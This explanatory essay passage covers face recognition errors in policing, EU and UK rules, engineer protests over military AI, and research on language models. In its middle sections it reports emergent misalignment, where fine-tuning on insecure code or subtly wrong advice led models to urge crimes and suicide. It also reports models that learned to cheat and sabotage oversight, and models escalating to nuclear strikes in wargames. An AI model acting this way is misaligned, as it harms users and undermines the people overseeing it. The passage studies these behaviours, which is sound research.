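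The software had found the right face, so even a perfect system would have led police to the same innocent man. A match shows at most who is in a picture, and police still had to find out who had sent this one.

By April 2026 the ACLU had counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The fourteenth person, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail on a Maryland warrant, although her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland. The real number is probably higher, because suspects may never learn that police used face recognition. The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests followed correct matches.

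British police run more than 25,000 face recognition searches a month on recorded images. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and required further enquiries (Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026)). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results. Staff had also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces.

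The inspectorate also found that forces don't always record their searches, according to Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group. This makes the rule on further evidence hard to enforce, because a supervisor who doesn't know that a case began with a match has no reason to ask what else supports it.

### The European Union's ban on live searches

Police can also connect the software to a street camera and compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist. Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act generally bans police from doing this in public places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Police may use the software this way to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes.

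Suppose police want to use face recognition to find a kidnapper who they think is taking a girl through a railway station. Their country must already have passed a law that allows such searches, and the police must have assessed the system's effects on people's rights and registered it in an EU database. They then have to ask a judge or an independent authority for permission, and the decision is binding (*Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*).

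The search must target a specific person and be limited in time and place. Police must weigh the harm to the girl if they don't search against the effects on everyone the cameras scan. *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that if there is no time to ask for permission first, police can start at once but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

Each state can decide whether to allow these exceptions. Searches found no public record of which states, if any, have used them.

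A judge's permission limits how many people police scan, and for what purpose. It does less to prevent a mistaken arrest, because the judge decides before the camera has matched anyone. In Williams's case, a magistrate approved the warrant, but the request left out the most important facts. Permission and second evidence therefore work best together, and the Act requires both for live searches. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the system's output alone.

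However, the ban would not have applied to the Detroit search. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act distinguishes live identification from searches of recorded images, which the ban does not cover. The known wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and the men in Florida all followed searches of recorded images.

### What British police report

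Britain has no such ban, and its police have greatly expanded their use of live face recognition. The table combines figures from police forces and press reports.

| Force | Period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, London | September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Metropolitan Police, London | 2025 | More than 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
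| Greater Manchester Police | Up to August 2026 | More than 1 million | 1 | – |
| British Transport Police | Pilot at London stations | – | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows overlap. The Metropolitan Police had made more than 2,100 arrests using live facial recognition cameras by the time it won a court challenge to them in 2026 (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*).

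More than a quarter of the 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Cameras can find people whom officers would not recognise in a crowd, and they have located missing people. But the figures don't show how many of these suspects police would have found anyway. The British Transport Police spent more than £320,000 on facial recognition without making an arrest (Big Brother Watch's *Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout*).

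The Metropolitan Police says 0.0003% of the faces it scans cause a false alert. The share of alerts that are false matters more for someone officers stop, for the same reason as in the hypothetical district of 100,000 people. That share was at most about 1% if each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert. In a trial in Western Australia, only 0.0009% of faces caused a false alert, but 8 of the 209 alerts, or nearly 4%, were false.

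Both shares are low, and officers can correct a false alert on the spot because the person is standing in front of them. Of the ten people in the first row, officers never stopped four and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Watchlists also hold far fewer than Michigan's 49 million photos, so they contain fewer lookalikes.

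Eight of those ten people were from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant (BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*). Whether that is right depends on what proportion of the passers-by were Black. Eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time if half of them were, but only about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. The algorithm isn't necessarily the cause, since Black passers-by would also have more lookalikes on a watchlist that contained many Black people.

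Big Brother Watch (2025) calls the cameras a mass surveillance tool and objects that most of the people they flagged were not wanted for arrest. But an alert can be correct even if the person isn't wanted for arrest. At a carnival in Manchester in August 2026, police had 34 alerts and made 11 arrests, and many of the other alerts were for registered sex offenders whose conditions officers then checked (Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026)). The objection to scanning millions of people is stronger, because it would still apply if the cameras were more accurate. Parliament has never passed a law specifically on live face recognition, though the government is expected to propose rules in its Police Reform Bill.

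### Scans by phone

Officers can also photograph someone with a phone and immediately search for a match, which Detroit's rules forbid. In 2025 South Wales officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way, including two children under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested (Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026)). Officers chose whom to scan, so the software didn't cause this gap. The force is reviewing its approach.

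American immigration officers use the Mobile Fortify app, which draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search covered all of them, it would return about 120 photos of strangers even at the high threshold in the hypothetical table. A correct match can help a citizen who is carrying no papers, but officers could detain that citizen because of a false one.

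Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. People can't opt out, and ICE keeps the data for 15 years, even on citizens (EPIC (2025)). In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), privacy groups object to letting officers treat a match as definitive. They point out that Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

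Officers in Chicago have reportedly used the app on minors, and the Department of Homeland Security has published no policy for it despite requests from Congress (Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*). Outsiders therefore can't tell what other evidence officers must look for before detaining someone. Chicago and Illinois have sued the department over the app, according to Just Futures Law (2026).

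## Why engineers remain uneasy

The people who build AI systems often know more about how they fail than the officials who buy them, and some refuse to build them for soldiers or police. Most of Axon's ethics board resigned over the Taser drone, and Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Experiments can't settle the objectors' moral reasons, but researchers have tested two of their technical worries. One is that changing one of a model's rules can change others, and the other is that language models make crises worse. A third worry, that one flaw can make a thousand copies of a program fail at once, can be assessed mostly by arithmetic.

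### Google's letter and its pledge

In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for analysing drone video. They also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. Global News reported that Google had said its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". This was true only in the narrow sense that software that labels a man in a video doesn't itself attack him, since the label can help to put him on a target list.

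The employees objected mainly on moral grounds, writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They also expected the contract to damage Google's brand and make hiring harder. They rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part anyway, writing that this made the work no less risky for Google, whose history, motto ("Don't Be Evil") and reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018). That is a reason for Google to stay out, but it doesn't show that anyone would be safer if another company did the work.

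Asaro, who supported the protest, cites a Gizmodo report that more than a dozen Google employees resigned. Google didn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out developing weapons and certain surveillance systems, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts.

None of the reasons quoted from the letter depended on how often Maven was wrong, since even a perfectly accurate version would have made Google part of "the business of war". The protest is therefore evidence of what many engineers were willing to build, not of how dangerous the software was.

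Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons on 4 February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as it is in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. An employee who could once object to a project simply because it involved weapons now has to argue that the oversight is inadequate.

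### Does relaxing one rule change the others?

Engineers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the examples. After they fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code, the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

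In their controls, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). So insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant quietly harming its user or helping with a legitimate request. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming.

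Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They kept the original 6,000 coding requests and generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each type.

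They then tested the copies with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

| Training | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice in any of the fields, or insecure code | Broad misalignment, slightly more from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice |
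| Correct advice, or secure code | No broad misalignment |
| A mix of correct and wrong answers | Depends on the share of wrong answers |
| Real coding tasks on which the model learned to cheat | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Insecure code, then about 200 harmless examples | Misalignment disappears |

To look for a cause, the researchers compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found that a feature linked to toxic characters had become more active. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. The model had apparently learned to play a bad character as well as to write bad code. In some models, the feature's activity revealed the problem before the ordinary tests did.

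The format of the training examples also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the likely origins of such features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did.

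A developer who fine-tunes a model for military use wants it to give authorised users correct answers, including on violent subjects. This is closer to the educational insecure code than to the hidden kind, so there is no good reason to assume that a model trained to discuss artillery will start recommending bank robbery. But none of these experiments tested a model fine-tuned on lawful military work, so they can't rule it out.

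The closest evidence comes from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues classed 7% of its answers as misaligned because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas (for example, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user), but it was not broadly misaligned. A model without refusal training is therefore not necessarily malicious, though such answers would be a serious problem if a distressed soldier asked it for help.

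In a second, less reassuring experiment, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers, to train two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini to give bad advice. The version without safety training became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Refusal training may therefore protect a model against later training mistakes. A defence developer that removes refusals and then accidentally rewards confident but wrong answers could cause more damage than either change alone.

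For the same reason, errors in military training data may be more dangerous than violent subject matter. A fluent answer that gives the wrong blast radius for a bomb resembles the subtly wrong advice that had the strongest effect in the experiments, while a correct answer resembles the good advice.

Defence developers have a good reason to reduce refusals, which can block lawful military work. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The 31 public models they tested refused between 26% and 98% of them. Because the veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, the models would refuse far fewer of a soldier's everyday questions. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models.

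The company also reduced refusals in one of its own models, and accuracy on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. Accuracy on such tasks can't reveal emergent misalignment, because a model can answer artillery questions correctly and still give a lonely soldier terrible advice. A developer could check for this with little effort by asking the model the same few dozen unrelated questions before and after each change. The developer would need that check to know whether the model needed repair, which might take a few hundred harmless examples, as it did in OpenAI's experiment.

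### Do language models escalate crises?

The second worry is that a model advising commanders would push them towards more force. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a wargame. In each game, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games.

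The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the whole game. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in one day without a clear pattern.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1–0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or behave safely. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." No sensible army would use such a model as an adviser, but the difference suggests that this training matters a lot.

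These models are now several generations old, and the researchers called their study a proof of concept. They also gave the countries conflicting goals, which made peace harder.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that such results had caused too much alarm. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Prompting it to consider de-escalation before each move cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its choices less random cut the score by 48%.

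An extra instruction of fewer than fifty words is an easy safeguard to add, and it worked on a model that should have been hard to control. But the game still became more violent as the days passed, and the researchers didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. If a short instruction can so easily make a model less aggressive, another might easily make it more aggressive, and a commander who wants bold options can write one.

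The most striking results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced an action with a more violent one.

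At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. Full strategic war occurred three times, but only once because a model, Gemini, deliberately chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to full strategic war.

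The models never chose any of the eight concession options, even when they were losing. Their mildest action was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Nuclear threats did little to restrain opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons without one, and lost all four of its games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of its eight games against the other models. A safety test without a deadline would have been misleading about how it behaves under pressure. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

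Payne also calls the games deliberately artificial, with fictional states and formal conditions for victory. A model that plays to win may treat a nuclear weapon as just another move, but it might behave differently if a general asked it for advice about a real city.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler questions but far more of them. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 multiple-choice scenarios and tested eight models on them. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model selected the use of nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Adding nuclear threats raised the figure to between 8% and 23%, depending on the model.

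GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap between 95% and less than 2% isn't simply a matter of testing different models. Part of it comes from the counting. Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

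1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup> ≈ 47%.

To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rivalry, the deadlines and the chain of earlier moves, which a single question can't reproduce. A low rate per answer is therefore not very reassuring if an army plans to ask a model for advice throughout a crisis.

The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asks once can't tell whether the answer is typical. But consistent answers aren't necessarily restrained. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

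The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be realistic.

Test designers can heavily influence the results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them always wins the game. A launch in this game therefore doesn't show what a model would advise when the enemy can strike back. Several models refuse when asked directly whether to launch, so the researchers offered them a scale of pressure from 0 to 10 instead. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they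 reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

The most relevant evidence that a model might make a commander's decisions worse comes from a wargame with human players, cited by Payne, in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. However, the game had no nuclear options and the models were older. The wargames run by Rivera and colleagues, Elbaum and Panter, and Payne had no human players for comparison, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers.

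Together, the studies justify keeping language models away from decisions about nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of such decisions. The studies don't show how likely a model is to start a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model won't make catastrophically escalatory decisions. Nobody can verify this about a human leader either, but leaders have got through about eighty years of crises without a nuclear war, and models have no such record.

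### One flaw, a thousand copies

Even if a model makes no more mistakes than people do, its mistakes may happen all at once. If 1,000 operators each check one target a day with a 1% chance of making a mistake, and their mistakes are independent, they make ten a day on average.

If 1,000 copies of one program replaced them, and the program were right on 99% of days, the average would still be ten mistakes a day, because 1% of 1,000 is ten. But the mistakes would all fall on the other 1% of days, when something the program can't handle, such as a new type of camouflage, makes every copy wrong.

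| | 1,000 independent operators | 1,000 copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes per day | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes on a typical day | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Mistakes on the worst 1% of days | About 18 or more | 1,000 |
| Chance of no mistakes in 100 days | Practically zero | 37% |

The last row may show the greatest danger. After 100 days, the army with human operators has made about 1,000 mistakes and had many chances to learn from them. The army with the program has a 37% chance of a perfect record, and its commanders might reasonably conclude that they no longer need anyone to check the targets.

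Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* operators each err with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two operators' errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the daily total, which measures how far it usually strays from the average, is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

With 1,000 operators and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 3 if the errors are independent, 10 if the correlation between any two operators' errors (*ρ*) is 0.01, and 99 if all the operators err together. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between any two operators, but it more than triples the standard deviation.

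People's mistakes are correlated too. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned the same drills and trusted the same radar classifications, and the staff who planned the strike at Minab used the same outdated entry. So replacing people with software doesn't always mean moving from the first column of the table to the second. But people trained alike still notice different things, as when Josh Hertel objected to a pound of explosive in Dallas, whereas identical copies of a program usually make the same mistake when given the same input.

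An enemy can also deliberately cause many drones to fail at once. A pattern of paint that fools one drone may fool the whole fleet, whereas fooling one human sentry gives an attacker little advantage against the next. The enemy can test the pattern in private on a captured drone, then wait to use it until the fleet is in the air.

Engineers can correct a flaw in every copy of shared software at once, whereas retraining 1,000 people takes months, and some will forget what they learned. This helps only if the army discovers the flaw before all the copies act on it. The army could give each update to 50 units first, so a fault that appears quickly would affect at most 50 targets. It could also equip half the units with software from one supplier and half with software from another, which would limit a single flaw to 500 targets unless both suppliers had trained their software on the same pictures.

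The arithmetic holds for any such system, but the correlation between copies' errors has to be measured in tests. It can't be inferred from the average error rate, which is the same in both columns of the table. Testers would have to run many copies under the same unusual conditions and report the worst result as well as the mean.

### The engineers who do the work

Many engineers know these risks and choose defence work anyway. Their best argument is that precise weapons can spare civilians. Arkin goes further and hopes robots will one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. The claim about precision has some support. Each miss lands an explosive somewhere nobody intended, and if Bondar's estimates for Ukraine are right, terminal guidance cuts misses from nearly six for every hit to about one for every three hits.

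Precision doesn't help if the target is wrong, as it was at Minab. It can also make attacks more attractive. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes because each seems safer, total civilian deaths rise by half. Engineers can measure the deaths per strike in advance, but the number of strikes depends on commanders and politicians, so engineers can't be sure that a more precise weapon will save lives.

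Supporters also point out that some older weapons are far worse at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. An anti-personnel landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child, and may do so decades after the war. A drone that recognises only air-defence launchers and stops searching after forty minutes is better on both counts, which is clear from how the weapons work, without statistics.

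But most countries have already banned those mines, so doing better than a landmine is a low standard. The fair comparison is with whatever the army would otherwise use, which may be unguided artillery or a drone with a careful pilot.

The third argument is that if careful people abstain, less careful ones will do the work. Fortune (2025) reported that when Google dropped its pledge, its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Elbaum and Panter similarly treat the use of language models in national security as inevitable, and would rather explain how to use them well than warn against using them.

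Events support the first half of this argument. Maven continued after Google left, and Palantir's version of it now helps American forces choose targets. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced a deal within hours. One company's refusal evidently doesn't stop an army that has other suppliers, though the protest at Google produced a pledge that lasted almost seven years.

The evidence is much weaker for the second half, that the replacement will be less careful. Nobody has shown that Google would have built a safer Maven than Palantir did. The wrong entry for the school at Minab was in the intelligence data, which a different supplier would also have received.

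A careful engineer who stays may prevent more harm than one who resigns, if the employer lets them delay a release until the tests are finished. If they can only write a warning, as Hawley did eleven years before the Patriot shootdowns, they may help build the system without making it safer.
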